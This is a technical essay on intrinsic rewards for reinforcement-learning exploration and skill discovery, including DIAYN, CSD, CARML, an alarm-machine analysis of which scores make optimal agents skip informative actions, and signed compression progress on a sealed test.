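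In all these cases the reward functions differ, and the classifier can tell the resulting behaviours apart. But an agent that can reach an adjacent cell in one step gains almost nothing from a skill for reaching it. In the maze, the score does not count the extra cells, which might matter later. The robot's limb height has almost no effect on how it moves.

*Controllability-Aware Unsupervised Skill Discovery* (Park, Lee and colleagues, 2023) gives a general reason why the discovered skills can differ only trivially. Mutual information stays the same under any invertible transformation of the states, so shrinking every distance to a millionth of its length would not change the score. The score also cannot exceed log₂ N for N skills, so once the classifier is always right, the agent gains nothing by spreading its skills further apart.

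This limit also keeps the score from favouring the keypad as empowerment does, because four skills can score 2 bits in the room as well as at the keypad. The screen of random images adds nothing to the score, because no skill affects what it shows. But skills that only move between neighbouring cells can score as high as skills that walk across the room.

Eysenbach and colleagues anticipated part of the problem. They warn that a slight difference is enough to distinguish two skills, and they include the bonus for random actions to counter this. A skill that acts randomly needs space around it, or it will stray into another skill's states. On the grid, this favours skills that wander over a quarter of the cells rather than stay in one. But the agent must still balance the bonus against the reward for being recognisable, and the bonus doesn't favour useful differences over trivial ones.

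### Running robots and frozen poses

DIAYN's first results looked much better than the grid example would suggest. Without any task reward, a simulated half-cheetah learned to do flips and to run forwards and backwards at various speeds, and a one-legged hopper learned to balance and hop. Laskin and colleagues later reported, however, that DIAYN's skills produced static poses. Park and colleagues found that an ant and a half-cheetah trained with DIAYN learned to pose but hardly changed location.

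In the hopper's case, Laskin and colleagues trace the difference to the simulator. OpenAI Gym, where Eysenbach and colleagues tested DIAYN, ends an episode when the hopper loses its balance, whereas the DeepMind Control Suite always runs for 1,000 steps. Laskin and colleagues trained another agent on a constant reward of 1 per step. In Gym, it outperformed DIAYN on the task's own reward because it had to stay upright to keep collecting the constant reward. In the Control Suite, both agents earned almost nothing.

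DIAYN's reward similarly encourages the agent to stay alive because, as Eysenbach and colleagues explain, subtracting log p(z) keeps the reward from falling below zero when the classifier does better than chance. The rule for ending episodes, which came from the simulator's designers, therefore probably helped the hopper learn to balance.

Laskin and colleagues also measured whether learning distinguishable skills helped robots with later tasks, and found that it sometimes hurt performance. They pre-trained each robot with DIAYN for 2 million steps without a task reward, then trained it for 100,000 steps with one. DIAYN did better than the same learning algorithm without pre-training on all four tasks for a four-legged robot, but worse on all four tasks for a two-legged walker and all four for a robot arm. On the walker's walking task, DIAYN averaged 498 points, compared with 748 without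 pre-training.

### Larger skill spaces

Four skills limit the score to 2 bits, so an obvious remedy is to allow more skills. Laskin and colleagues' method, CIC, describes each skill with 64 numbers instead of a label from a short list. Its skills performed poorly with fewer than 10 numbers and best with 64. On the 12 tasks, CIC reached 77% of expert performance, averaged over the middle half of runs, while DIAYN reached 40%. On every task, CIC also beat the algorithm without pre-training.

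But CIC also changed the reward to the entropy of the agent's movements between states, which is a form of coverage. It uses the link between skills and states only to learn a compact description of those movements, then calculates the entropy from that description. In a smaller comparison on eight tasks, adding a classifier term to the reward lowered average performance from 0.78 to 0.62. APT, a method with a similar entropy reward but no skills, reached 0.65 on the full set of 12. Much of the improvement over DIAYN may therefore come from rewarding coverage. Rewarding coverage could make the screen of random images attractive to the agent again, unless the learned description leaves the images out.

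More skills can also create a new problem, because with 100 skills on the grid, the agent could memorise the map by assigning one to each cell. Laskin and colleagues note that nobody has yet encountered this in practice, because existing methods use few skills relative to the number of possible states.

Le Tolguenec and colleagues keep a small set of skills and direct each one towards places that earlier policies rarely visited and that the other skills seldom reach. As in CIC, rewarding coverage is part of the remedy. They report better exploration than existing methods in mazes and robot control tasks, but their new objective loses the theoretical guarantee of being a lower bound on mutual information.

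### Paying for distance

Another approach is to reward skills for moving far apart. LSD, a method from 2022 that Park and colleagues build on, converts each state s into a short list of numbers φ(s) and treats each skill z as a direction. The reward for moving from s to s′ is

r = (φ(s′) − φ(s)) · z

Training constrains φ so that the difference between φ(s) and φ(s′) can never exceed the ordinary distance between the states. Over an episode, the intermediate terms cancel, and the total reward depends only on how far the agent has travelled in direction z. This solves the grid example because the corners are between 5.7 and 7.1 units from a cell near the centre, while an adjacent cell is one unit away.

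Rewarding distance also has a trivial solution. In a simulation of a robot arm beside an object, the state includes the positions of both. The arm can travel far without touching the object, so LSD learns skills that only wave the arm in different directions. A viewer can easily tell these skills apart, but they are little help to someone who wants the object moved.

Park and colleagues therefore measure distance by how unusual a movement is for the current skills. Their method, CSD, trains a network to predict the next state and how much it typically varies. If the parts of the state vary independently, the new distance is

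d(s,s′) = Σ ((actual value − predicted value) / typical variation)²

where the sum runs over the parts of the state. Suppose the arm's position typically varies by 5 cm per step and the object's by 0.1 cm. An unpredicted arm movement of 5 cm then counts as 1, while an unpredicted object movement of 1 cm counts as 100. Once the robot has learned to push the object, its typical variation might rise to 1 cm, and the same push would count as only 1. The agent then has more to gain from something it can't yet do.

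In a simulated kitchen, the distance was large for the sliding cabinet at first and fell when the agent learned to open it. The agent then learned to lift the kettle and open the microwave. With 16 skills, CSD completed an average of 10 of the 13 tasks in at least one of 50 attempts. DIAYN completed 4 and LSD 2, so rewarding ordinary distance did no better there than rewarding mutual information.

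Park and colleagues acknowledge that CSD may miss skills that involve slow movement, because it still favors large changes. The method is also based on the assumption that objects that are hard to move are worth moving. That assumption suits a test made up of kitchen chores, but the formula would reward knocking over a kettle as much as lifting it if both were equally unusual.

### Noise on the classifier's input

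For differences too small to see, Xie and colleagues propose the simpler remedy of adding random noise to what the classifier observes. If the noise in the limb's height is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 cm, the best possible classifier can tell 9 cm from 10 cm only 69% of the time. The heights must differ by about 4.1 cm for it to be right 98% of the time, so the skills have to move further apart to earn the full reward.

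However, the classifier can combine many small differences. If 100 independent readings each differ by 1 cm between two skills, it will almost never be wrong, despite the noise. A larger difference also isn't necessarily useful, since lifting a limb 4 cm higher may not affect where the robot goes. Xie and colleagues use pictures to show the collapse that occurs without noise, but they don't measure how much the noise improves the skills.

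### Telling the classifier what matters

Designers can also restrict the classifier's input. When Eysenbach and colleagues gave it only the ant's centre of mass, DIAYN's skills had to differ in where the ant went. This restriction helped the ant reach a series of waypoints. Methods before CSD learned to move objects if researchers gave the classifier only the object's coordinates. CSD did about as well without this hint as the best earlier method did with it, and CSD did better still when given the hint.

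*Safe Reinforcement Learning with Minimal Supervision* (Quessy, Richardson and East, 2025) used DIAYN without such guidance in a small navigation test, where a point moving in two dimensions has to get around a block to reach a goal. None of the 64 skills reached the goal, and longer training didn't help because DIAYN began to overfit. The skills spread out over the available space, but most of that space was neither the goal nor useful for reaching it.

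Quessy and colleagues then switched to a related method whose reward can include a target. They based the target on the distance to the goal, but also needed a penalty for hitting the block and a bonus for reaching the goal, which put most of the task back into the reward. With only four skills, one now reached the goal, though it had difficulty stopping there. Trials with 16 and 64 skills took too long to produce anything useful.

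DIAYN's skills can still be useful for navigation when combined, even if each one misses the goal on its own. In a different two-dimensional test, Eysenbach and colleagues trained a controller to switch between skills during an episode, and its performance on 25 evenly spaced goals improved as the number of skills grew. However, training the controller requires a task reward.

### Generated rewards as practice tasks

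Training on a reward function can also be useful practice, even if nobody wants the behaviour it produces. In *Unsupervised Meta-Learning for Reinforcement Learning*, Gupta, Eysenbach and colleagues (2018) ran DIAYN, discarded its policy and kept the classifier. They used the classifier's rewards as training tasks for MAML, an algorithm that looks for starting weights from which a network can learn a new task in a few updates. They then gave the learner tasks with ordinary rewards in the same environment.

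The experiments used a point moving in two dimensions, a half-cheetah running at given speeds and an ant reaching given positions. In all three, practice on DIAYN's rewards led to faster learning than starting from scratch. It also worked better than starting from DIAYN's own policy, so the rewards were more useful than the skills they had trained. Tasks designed by hand did better on the ant, but their advantage on the other two mostly disappeared after the first updates.

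Rewards from a classifier with random weights also sped up learning for the point and the ant. These rewards were not selected for mutual information or any other score, so some of the benefit must come from practising varied tasks in the same environment. DIAYN's rewards helped more on the harder tasks, which suggests that selecting for mutual information also helps.

Gupta and colleagues also offer a theoretical argument about a learner that explores until it finds a hidden goal. If the learner ends an episode at the goal with probability ρ, it needs 1/ρ episodes on average. On the 10-by-10 grid, a learner that ends in every cell equally often needs an average of 100 episodes for any goal, and no other way of exploring has a better worst case. They prove that maximising mutual information between skills and final states produces evenly spread practice goals. However, the proof assumes that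 the dynamics are predictable and that every state can have its own skill. With only four skills, the agent may practise four adjacent goals and never learn to look for the other 96.

CARML, a method that works from camera images, tries to keep the practice tasks varied. Jabri, Hsu and colleagues (2019), in *Unsupervised Curricula for Visual Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, first sort the agent's past experience into groups of similar episodes. Each group z then defines a reward function:

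r_z(s) = λ log q(s|z) − log q(s)

q(s|z) is how common the state is within the group, and q(s) is how common it is overall. The designer chooses λ between 0 and 1. When λ is 1, the formula is DIAYN's reward in another form, and when λ is 0, it rewards only rare states. The agent trains on these rewards, adds the new experience to the old, and regroups all of it.

Jabri and colleagues tested CARML in a virtual room with five objects, where the agent had 200 steps to work out which object earned a reward and go to it. The agent succeeded in up to 71% of tests when the objects stayed in place and 59% when their positions varied. Other methods needed more than a hundred times as many steps to do as well on a single task. A version that used only a classifier, much like DIAYN, produced practice tasks that varied too little, and its agent did worse.

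Generated rewards helped later learning, but the tests favoured them. Most required the agent to reach a place or move at a certain speed, and rewards based on visited states already train that kind of behaviour. CARML's advantage was smaller when a robot arm had to push an object to a target. Jabri and colleagues attribute this partly to a mismatch between what the task required and the visual features that were easiest to tell apart. They add that their objective is "in no way guaranteed to be correlated with objectives of test tasks". They therefore advise checking successive versions of the learner during training, which requires some of the task measures that intrinsic scores were supposed to replace.

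## What an optimal agent does under each score: the alarm example

When a trained agent scores well but learns little, its training may not have found the best policy, or the estimate of its score may be wrong. In *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?*, Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett (2026) rule out both explanations by deriving mathematically the policies that maximise each of several intrinsic scores, without training any agents. They then measure how much those policies learn about their environment. In one simple environment, the policies that maximise a count bonus, predictive surprise or empowerment all miss a fact that a single button press would have revealed.

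### The alarm machine

A machine has an alarm that either rings once after an unknown delay or never rings. The agent has one "inspect" button and two "play" buttons, and its first press permanently fixes the machine's mode.

If the agent inspects, the display immediately shows whether the alarm will ever ring, then goes dark. If the agent plays, the display stays on, starting with a random digit and colour. After that, the agent's choice of button determines the digit and a fair coin determines the colour. In both modes, every second observation after the first shows whether the alarm is ringing then. An agent that plays therefore still hears the alarm, but gets no advance notice.

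The agent knows all of this from the start, except whether and when the alarm will ring. It knows exactly how the display works, so it has nothing to learn from the display. The colour is a small version of the random screen from the earlier example, and the digit is a small version of the keypad.

### A test of exploration

Viteri and colleagues compare two policies by asking whether the record of one could be used to imitate the record of the other. Suppose one agent inspects, another plays, and both write down everything they do and see. Somebody who has only the inspecting agent's record can convincingly imitate the playing agent's record by choosing buttons as that agent would, flipping coins for the colours and copying the alarm readings. The reverse doesn't work, because an imitation of the inspecting agent's record must begin with whether the alarm will ever ring. If the alarm hasn't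 rung yet, the playing agent's record fits both a machine that will ring later and one that never will.

In symbols, let Q be a possible world, which here means a particular delay or "never". Let K(Q) be the distribution of histories that a policy produces in that world, and T(Q) the distribution to be reproduced. A decoder G turns one history into another. It may use randomness, but it doesn't know which world it is in. The error is

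δ = min over G of [max over Q of d(G(K(Q)), T(Q))]

where d is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. The maximum over Q means that one decoder has to work in every possible world. D is the error that remains, however long the policy runs, when the target is the result of inspecting.

If s is the probability that a policy inspects at the start, then

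D = (1 − s)/2

A decoder can copy the answer when the agent inspected and flip a coin when it didn't, which gives this error. No decoder does better, because for any running time there is a world where the alarm rings later and a world where it never rings. A playing agent's history is the same in both, but the correct answers are opposite, so any way of guessing is wrong at least half the time in one of them. A policy that always plays therefore has D = 1/2, the same as an agent with no data.

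One policy strictly dominates another if its history can eventually reproduce any finite history of the other as accurately as desired, but not the other way round. Inspecting strictly dominates every policy that has any chance of playing.

The test builds on a 1951 theorem by David Blackwell. As *Stochastic Optimization and Coupling* (2026) states it, one experiment is at least as valuable as another for every statistical decision problem if and only if adding noise to the first can produce the second. The test therefore doesn't require a list of future tasks. Viteri and colleagues add that if payoffs lie between 0 and 1, working from an imitation with error δ lowers the payoff by at most δ. *Reinforcement Learning in MDPs with Information-Ordered Policies* (2025) uses a similar ordering to learn faster, because data from one policy can then help evaluate another.

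Judging an agent by its worst world is severe. When Viteri and colleagues need a prior, they give "never" a probability of 1/2 and make each successive delay half as likely as the one before. After ten silent alarm readings, the chance that the alarm will still ring is only 1 in 1,025, so a designer who cares about the average case could reasonably say that the playing agent has lost very little. That argument fails in the smaller environments below, where there are only two possible worlds and an agent that skips the informative action never learns which one it is in.

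### Scores that favour playing

The count bonus rewards rare observations. Each digit and colour pair, and each alarm reading, counts as one of four labels. If the agent has already seen a label N times, seeing it again earns 1/√(N + 1). Once the display goes dark, nearly every observation has the same label, so the bonus shrinks quickly. Over H steps, an inspecting agent can collect at most 2√H + 2. An agent that keeps pressing the second play button collects at least 2√(2H − 4) − 4, because its observations are spread over more labels. At 64 steps, the playing agent collects at least 18.3 and the inspecting agent at most 18. At 10,000 steps, these bounds are about 279 and 202. Viteri and colleagues prove that every maximising policy plays at every horizon of 64 steps or more. Over an infinite run, every policy's total is infinite and its average per step is zero, so all policies tie.

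Predictive surprise gives a reward of −log₂ q for an observation that was forecast with probability q, so less likely observations earn more. The forecasts here are ideal and take the display's rules into account, but a fair coin is still unpredictable. Each new colour therefore earns an average of one bit forever, while a dark display earns nothing. The same behaviour maximises a related reward, −q. Both rewards come from *AIXIjs* (2017), where agents that maximised them stopped exploring and watched a source of noise next to their starting square, while an agent rewarded for information gain explored normally.

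These results hold for any discount γ between 0 and 1, where each step of delay multiplies the reward by γ. Even when γ is close to 1, which gives future rewards more weight, the agent doesn't inspect, because the display keeps producing reward at later steps.

Viteri and colleagues calculate empowerment from a sequence of button presses to the last observation. While the display is on, the final press determines the digit, which gives one bit of empowerment. An alarm reading or a dark display gives zero bits because no press affects it. Playing therefore scores half a bit per step on average, and inspecting scores zero after the first step. The length of the sequence makes no difference. This calculation covers only sequences the agent fixes in advance and uses only the last observation.

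As with the keypad, the agent has real control. The playing policy is degenerate only if the designer used empowerment as a sign of exploration.

### Three smaller environments

Some scores apply to states rather than raw observations, so Viteri and colleagues built separate environments for them. In each, one action reveals an unknown bit, and D is the error in reproducing what that action would have shown.

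The first environment is for state-visitation entropy, a form of coverage. The agent starts in one state and has two actions. "Test" leads to one of two final states, depending on the unknown bit, and "random" leads to either with equal probability. With γ = 0.9, "test" gives an entropy of 0.47 bits and "random" gives 1.37 bits. Every maximising policy therefore chooses "random", and D is 1/2. The entropy of "random" is higher only because the final state varies between runs. In each run, the agent visits the starting state and one final state whichever action it takes, so counting the distinct states per run, as Alet and colleagues' search did, would give a tie.

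The maximum occupancy principle rewards uncertainty in the agent's choices and in what follows from them. The agent can read the bit, which has only one possible outcome in any given world, or choose noise, which leads to one of two states at random. If it reads with probability p, its score in bits is h(p) + (1 − p), where h(p) is the entropy of a choice with probabilities p and 1 − p. This is highest at p = 1/3, when reading and the two noisy outcomes are all equally likely. D is then (1 − 1/3)/2 = 1/3.

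In the DIAYN example, the agent has two skills and can read the bit or go to one of two labelled states. If both skills ever read the bit, they sometimes end in the same state, which lowers the score. So at most one skill reads the bit in any pair that maximises the score. Since the agent picks each skill half the time, it reads the bit with probability at most 1/2, and D lies between 1/4 and 1/2.

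### Why information gain inspects, and when it stops caring

Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter (2013) showed in *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments* that an agent that maximises information gain does not treat noise as information, so it gains no information from the display's colours. On the alarm machine, every policy that maximises information gain inspects, regardless of the discount or how short the run is.

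If the score is the undiscounted total over an infinite run, all policies tie at 2 bits. The inspecting agent gains one bit immediately and another on average from hearing when the alarm rings. The playing agent gains the same 2 bits more slowly, which would lower a discounted score but does not change the infinite total. A policy that always plays is therefore among the maximisers, with D = 1/2. Its average uncertainty shrinks to zero, although there is always some world in which it would guess wrongly.

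Real searches use finite runs, so an exact tie will not arise, but a near-tie could. Under the same prior, the inspecting agent's lead in total information gain is one bit at the start but only about 0.006 bits after ten alarm readings. An outer loop that ranked policies by total information gain at that point would need very precise estimates to rank inspecting higher.

### Three bits in stages beat four at once

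Some objectives reward the size of each change in belief instead of the reduction in uncertainty. One adds up the absolute changes in the probabilities of all possible worlds. This works even better than information gain on the alarm machine, because agents that maximise it also inspect under the infinite total.

It fails when the agent can choose how it receives information. Viteri and colleagues describe an environment with four unknown bits, which make 16 equally likely worlds. One action reveals all four bits immediately. Another reveals three of them, one at a time, and makes the fourth impossible to learn.

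Learning one bit rules out half of the remaining worlds and doubles the probability of the others. The excluded worlds lose a total probability of 1/2 and the others gain 1/2, so the reward is 1. Learning three bits one at a time earns 3. Learning all four bits at once raises one world from 1/16 to 1 and lowers the other 15 from 1/16 to 0, which earns 15/16 + 15/16 = 1.875. A single change of belief can never earn more than 2, but a series of changes has no such limit.

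| Reward, without discounting | Four bits at once | Three bits in stages |
|---|---|---|
| Information gain | 4 | 3 |
| Squared changes in belief (Brier) | 0.94 | 0.44 |
| Absolute changes in belief | 1.88 | 3 |
| Hellinger distance, another measure of change | 1.5 | 1.76 |

The absolute and Hellinger rewards add up every change in the agent's beliefs, so their totals depend on the whole path those beliefs take. Total information gain and the total Brier reward depend, on average, only on the agent's uncertainty at the beginning and the end, because the intermediate values cancel, as they do in Metoyer's rewards for relieving needs.

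This table gives D for the policies that maximise each score. Viteri and colleagues warn against ranking the scores by values from different environments.

| Score | Environment | How rewards add up | D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count bonus | alarm | total over 64 steps or more | 1/2 |
| Predictive surprise | alarm | any discount | 1/2 |
| Empowerment | alarm | any discount, or average per step | 1/2 |
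| State-visitation entropy | three states | any discount | 1/2 |
| Maximum occupancy | five states | any discount | 1/3 |
| DIAYN | five states | long-run state frequencies | 1/4 to 1/2 |
| Information gain | alarm | any discount | 0 |
| Information gain | alarm | infinite undiscounted total | 0 to 1/2 (all policies tie) |
| Information gain | four bits | any discount, or none | 0 |
| Absolute or Hellinger change | alarm | any discount, or none | 0 |
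| Absolute or Hellinger change | four bits | γ of at least 0.9, or no discount | 1/2 |

### When information gain is safe to maximise

Viteri and colleagues prove that the tie can't happen when there are finitely many possible worlds, actions and observations, and the prior gives every world a positive probability. Under these conditions, a policy that strictly dominates another has a strictly higher undiscounted total information gain, so maximising the total never selects a strictly dominated policy. The same is true of the Brier reward.

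The proof relies on the probability a of the least likely world. A decoder with average error ε has an error of at most ε/a in any world, so its worst error goes to zero as its average error does. With 16 equally likely worlds, for example, an average error of 0.001 means an error of at most 0.016 in any world. The alarm machine has infinitely many worlds with probabilities that approach zero, so it has no least likely world and the proof doesn't apply.

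The guarantee also holds for some infinite sets of worlds, provided the prior has finite entropy and the set contains the limits of its own sequences. The set of worlds in the alarm example fails the second condition. As the delay grows, the worlds approach a machine that answers "yes, it will ring" and then stays silent forever, but the set contains no such machine.

The theorem also requires an undiscounted total, although discounting made the agent inspect the alarm. Suppose one action reveals a bit immediately and nothing afterwards, while another reveals nothing for ten steps and then reveals both that bit and a second one. The slower action strictly dominates, because the test allows any amount of time. But with γ = 0.9, its discounted total is only 2 × 0.9¹⁰ = 0.70 bits, against 1 bit for the faster action. A fitness score that stopped counting before the tenth step would also wrongly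 rank the faster action higher. An outer loop therefore needs runs long enough to include slow discoveries, but on the alarm machine longer runs make inspecting and playing harder to tell apart.

Being a good explorer also doesn't make an agent harmless. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, study agents that eventually act as well as possible from wherever they find themselves, in any environment a computer could simulate. To guarantee this, an agent has to keep trying everything. Cohen and colleagues prove that, if no course of action brings nearly maximal reward forever, every conceivable event either happens or becomes permanently out of reach. So the agent is eventually destroyed or so restricted that it can no longer destroy itself.

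Two of the agents they discuss explore by seeking information gain. Orseau and colleagues proved that their information-seeking agent avoids actions that lead to inescapable traps, presumably because a trapped agent has little left to learn. But this protects only the agent's access to information, so an experiment that harms someone else would still score well if it leaves the agent free to continue.

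### A repaired score and its limits

For worlds that don't meet the theorem's conditions, Viteri and colleagues build a score directly from their test. They make an infinite list of experiments that approximates every finite experiment the agent could run. The score is

J = 1 − Σ wⱼℓⱼ

where ℓⱼ is the error that remains when the policy's history has to reproduce experiment j, and the weights wⱼ are positive and add up to 1. This score rises with every strict improvement in exploration, for any set of worlds. On the alarm machine, its only maximisers inspect.

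The weights matter when no policy can learn everything. If a machine has two unknown bits and lets the agent read only one, a policy that reads the first with probability s has an error of (1 − s)/2 on the first bit and s/2 on the second. No choice of s dominates another, so the designer's weights determine which bit the agent reads.

A more serious problem is that no general algorithm can compute the score. Suppose a policy runs a computer program in the background, waits, and presses a button to reveal an unknown bit if the program ever stops. The policy explores fully if the program stops and learns nothing otherwise. Computing its score accurately enough would therefore show whether the program stops, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can determine this for every program. The same argument applies to any score that is consistent with the ordering and ranks revealing the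 bit above waiting forever. Short runs in small, fully specified worlds avoid the problem.

Viteri and colleagues tested finite versions of the score in 22 such cases, each with four or eight possible worlds. They computed the best three-step policy for each objective, then checked how well its history could reproduce the hardest of 32,768 four-step experiments. In 18 cases, the policy that minimised the average error over the three-step experiments did better on this check than the policy that maximised the Brier reward. It tied in two cases and did worse in two.

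Other comparisons were less favourable. When Viteri and colleagues instead minimised the largest error, while requiring at least as much Brier reward as the average-error policy earned, the resulting policies beat the average-error ones in 15 cases and lost in six. With four steps to collect data, Brier policies reproduced a set of reference experiments to within 0.02 in six cases, while policies for each version of the new score did so in four. With five steps, the new versions succeeded in 14 and 16 cases and Brier in ten. In an earlier benchmark of ten cases, the new score tied with Brier in five and lost in five. Viteri and colleagues also designed parts of the larger study after inspecting its cases, and they claim no general advantage for their score.

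### Exact maximisers and trained agents

Ordinary training doesn't produce agents that maximise a score exactly, and some of the scores that fail on the alarm machine do well in practice. In *Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation*, Keller, Kutscher and colleagues (2026) trained agents on 24 intrinsic rewards in a common framework. Each agent used its experience to build a world model, a network that predicts what will happen next. The researchers then used the model to train behaviour for tasks the agent had not pursued.

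Curiosity rewards gave the best results overall. In Craftax, a game of gathering and crafting, a simple reward for prediction error did especially well. This reward is close to predictive surprise, which makes an ideal agent watch coloured digits. Many rewards based on entropy, empowerment or skills did no better there than random exploration. The best agent reached only 51% of the performance of one trained on the task.

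Prediction error may have worked because the game contained no noise as rewarding as its unexplored parts, or because training ended long before the agents would have found such noise. Keller and colleagues tested neither explanation. If the second explanation is right, a stronger learner might do worse with the same reward.

### What a better search would find

Suppose an outer loop ranks reward functions for the alarm machine by empowerment. One candidate pays the agent for inspecting and another pays it for playing. Both are trivial to learn, so training produces the behaviour each one rewards. The reward for playing scores higher by half a bit per step. Adding thousands of candidates can't change the result, because no policy scores higher than playing. More accurate estimates and longer training wouldn't change it either, since the score is already exact and the policy already optimal.

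A search over reward functions can't always reach the exact maximiser. Zahavy, Desjardins and colleagues (2021), in *Reward is Enough for Convex MDPs*, show that some goals, including pure exploration, can't be expressed as a fixed reward for each state and action. In the maximum occupancy example, this limit can make the outcome worse. The highest-scoring policy reads the bit one time in three, but a fixed reward can only make reading better than noise, worse, or equally good. If training settles on a single action, the outer loop must select either always reading, which scores 0 bits, or always choosing noise, which scores 1 bit. It selects noise, which raises D from 1/3 to 1/2.

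Stronger learners also bring the outcome closer to the score's maximum. In *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010) found that a well-chosen reward function can make up for short planning, but that this benefit disappeared once a simulated bird could plan the eight steps needed to reach any worm. They conjecture that this holds generally, so that an unlimited agent gains nothing from a reward that differs from the designer's objective. If so, a sufficiently strong learner trained directly on empowerment could end up playing with the display, just as the search over rewards does.

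## Paying for learning on a fixed test: signed compression progress

Several of the scores that fail on the alarm machine keep rewarding an agent that has nothing left to learn. A score could instead reward the agent only when its predictions improve on data it can't choose. Mittal and Gupta (2026), in *Signed Compression Progress on a Sealed Audit is Goodhart-Resistant*, prove that the total reward from such a score cannot exceed the real improvement on that data. The proof is two lines long, but its conditions are hard to meet in an outer loop.

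### Paying for improvement instead of error

Schmidhuber (2008), in *Driven by Compression Progress*, restates the old proposal to reward better predictions in terms of data compression. A program that predicts data well can also store it in fewer bits, because it mainly has to record what it got wrong. Newton's law of gravity, for example, shortens any record of falling apples. Schmidhuber's agent stores everything it has seen and done, keeps improving its compressor, and earns the number of bits that each improvement saves:

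r = C(old compressor, history) − C(new compressor, history)

C is the number of bits needed to store the history. A dark room soon yields no reward because its record is already as short as it can be, and a screen of white noise yields none because no compressor can shorten its record.

Both compressors compress the same history, so the agent can't earn any single reward by switching to easier data. But the history keeps growing, and the agent's actions partly determine what is added. Every observation that is hard to compress adds bits that the agent may later earn reward for removing.

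In *Compression Progress, Pseudorandomness, & Hyperbolic Discounting*, Looks describes a thought experiment by Steve Rayhawk in which an agent exploits this. A pseudorandom number generator turns a short number, the seed, into a long sequence that looks random. With a 30-bit seed, the sequence could be about a billion bits long. An agent too limited to try every seed must first store the whole sequence. It then looks up the seed and replaces the billion bits with 30 bits and a short program. The reward is about a billion bits, and a longer seed would give a larger reward. As with the keypad, there is no measurement error, since the agent has found a much shorter description. Looks suggests weighting data by importance, so that the agent is rewarded for compressing books or faces but not for compressing this sequence.

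### Why the total is limited

Mittal and Gupta keep the data fixed. Let θₜ be the agent's model after t steps, and let E(θ) be its average loss on a hidden test distribution. The loss on each example is −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the correct answer. The reward is the fall in this loss:

rₜ = E(θₜ₋₁) − E(θₜ)

It is negative whenever the model gets worse. The proof consists of writing out the sum:

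r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T = [E(θ₀) − E(θ₁)] + [E(θ₁) − E(θ₂)] + … + [E(θ_T₋₁) − E(θ_T)]

= E(θ₀) − E(θ_T)

The intermediate losses cancel, as the intermediate drives do in Metoyer's rewards. If the loss goes from 2.0 to 1.5, up to 1.7 and down to 1.2, the rewards are 0.5, −0.2 and 0.5, which add up to the first loss minus the last, 0.8. Since this loss can't fall below zero, the total can't exceed the initial loss E(θ₀), however long the agent runs.

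Randomness in the test lowers the limit further. Suppose one part of the test is to predict a fair coin toss, and the model initially gives heads a probability of 90%. Its average loss is 1.74 bits. No model can average less than 1 bit, the entropy of the toss, so the total reward from this part, for learning that the coin is fair, is at most 0.74 bits. Mittal and Gupta call the 1-bit minimum the entropy floor.

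A real test set is only a sample from the test distribution. Let Δ be the largest difference, over all the models the agent might reach, between the loss on the sample and the true loss. At worst, the sample makes the first model look worse by Δ and the last one look better by Δ, so

measured total ≤ E(θ₀) − E(θ_T) + 2Δ

The number of steps doesn't matter, because only the first and last models remain in the sum. For N models fixed in advance and losses between 0 and R, a standard result gives

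Δ ≤ R √(ln(2N/δ) / 2n)

with probability at least 1 − δ, where n is the number of test examples. Halving this bound takes four times as many examples. In Mittal and Gupta's measurements, Δ shrank in proportion to n to the power −0.527, close to the predicted −0.5.

### Four ways to earn more than was learned

The guarantee fails if the score counts only gains, because an agent can then forget something, relearn it and collect the same reward again. When Mittal and Gupta cycled a model between better and worse states, the gains-only score reached 1.42, even though the model ended slightly worse than it began. The signed score was correctly negative, at −0.07.

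Some methods for choosing practice tasks use the absolute value of progress, so a decline counts as much as a gain. *Accuracy-based Curriculum Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) does this to send the learner back to skills it is losing, and *OMNI* (2023) also uses an absolute value. This makes sense for scheduling practice, but a fitness computed the same way would reward forgetting as well as relearning.

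The second failure comes from measuring progress on data the agent chose. Progress was about 29 or 30 on the agent's own training stream but between 0.72 and 0.74 on the hidden test, so measuring on the stream overstated progress by a factor of about 40. When the stream was most heavily biased, the model became slightly worse on the hidden test.

An agent can also memorise the test. Mittal and Gupta trained a model directly on a test set of 24 examples. Its apparent gain was 2.39, but its loss on fresh examples rose by 1.50. The inequality still holds, but it rules out very little because Δ is so large.

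Hiding the examples isn't enough if the agent can query the score repeatedly. In another experiment, an attacker saw only its scores on a 200-example test and used 8,000 of those scores to choose changes to its model. Its measured progress exceeded its progress on fresh data by an average of 3.24, compared with the 2Δ bound of 1.64, and the gap exceeded the bound in all 20 runs.

This doesn't contradict the theorem. For 8,000 models fixed in advance, with δ = 0.05 and Mittal and Gupta's loss cap of about 4.6, the formula gives Δ = 0.82, so 2Δ = 1.64. But the attacker chose its models after seeing earlier scores, so it could have reached far more models than the 8,000 it tried.

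The attack succeeded in every run with tests of up to 800 examples and in none with 3,200 or more. Scoring each query on a fresh random part of the test reduced the gap to 1.37, while rounding the scores or releasing only one score reduced it to zero. The ladder method, from machine learning competitions, also reduced it to zero. It announces a new score only when that score clearly beats the previous best. But an agent rewarded from those announcements would not be penalised for later forgetting, so this defence removes part of the signed accounting.

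### A small lead over random choice

Mittal and Gupta also tested whether signed progress helps a model learn. The model trained on puzzles that require turning one coloured grid into another. Of the 32 puzzle families, 24 followed learnable rules and 8 were pure noise. A scheduler chose which family to practise next, and only its reward differed between the main conditions. The oracle was told which families were noise and never chose them. Each result is an average over 20 runs.

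| Basis for choosing the next family | Accuracy on active grid cells | Share of training spent on noise |
|---|---|---|
| Signed progress on the hidden test | 0.387 | 21.9% |
| Prediction error | 0.338 | 50.4% |
| Random network distillation (RND) | 0.371 | 25.1% |
| ICM | 0.347 | 17.9% |
| Uniform sampling | 0.376 | 25.0% |
| Oracle | 0.391 | 0% |

Signed progress beat uniform sampling by only 0.011, or about one extra correct cell in 90. The oracle beat uniform sampling by only 0.015, so the experiment left little room for a better result. Mittal and Gupta consider the reduced time on noise more robust than the gain in accuracy. But signed progress still spent over a fifth of its training on noise, and ICM spent less but also learned less. Prediction error did much worse than uniform sampling, which is the clearest result. The experiment supports signed progress as protection against a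 bad choice of practice, but gives little reason to expect much faster learning.

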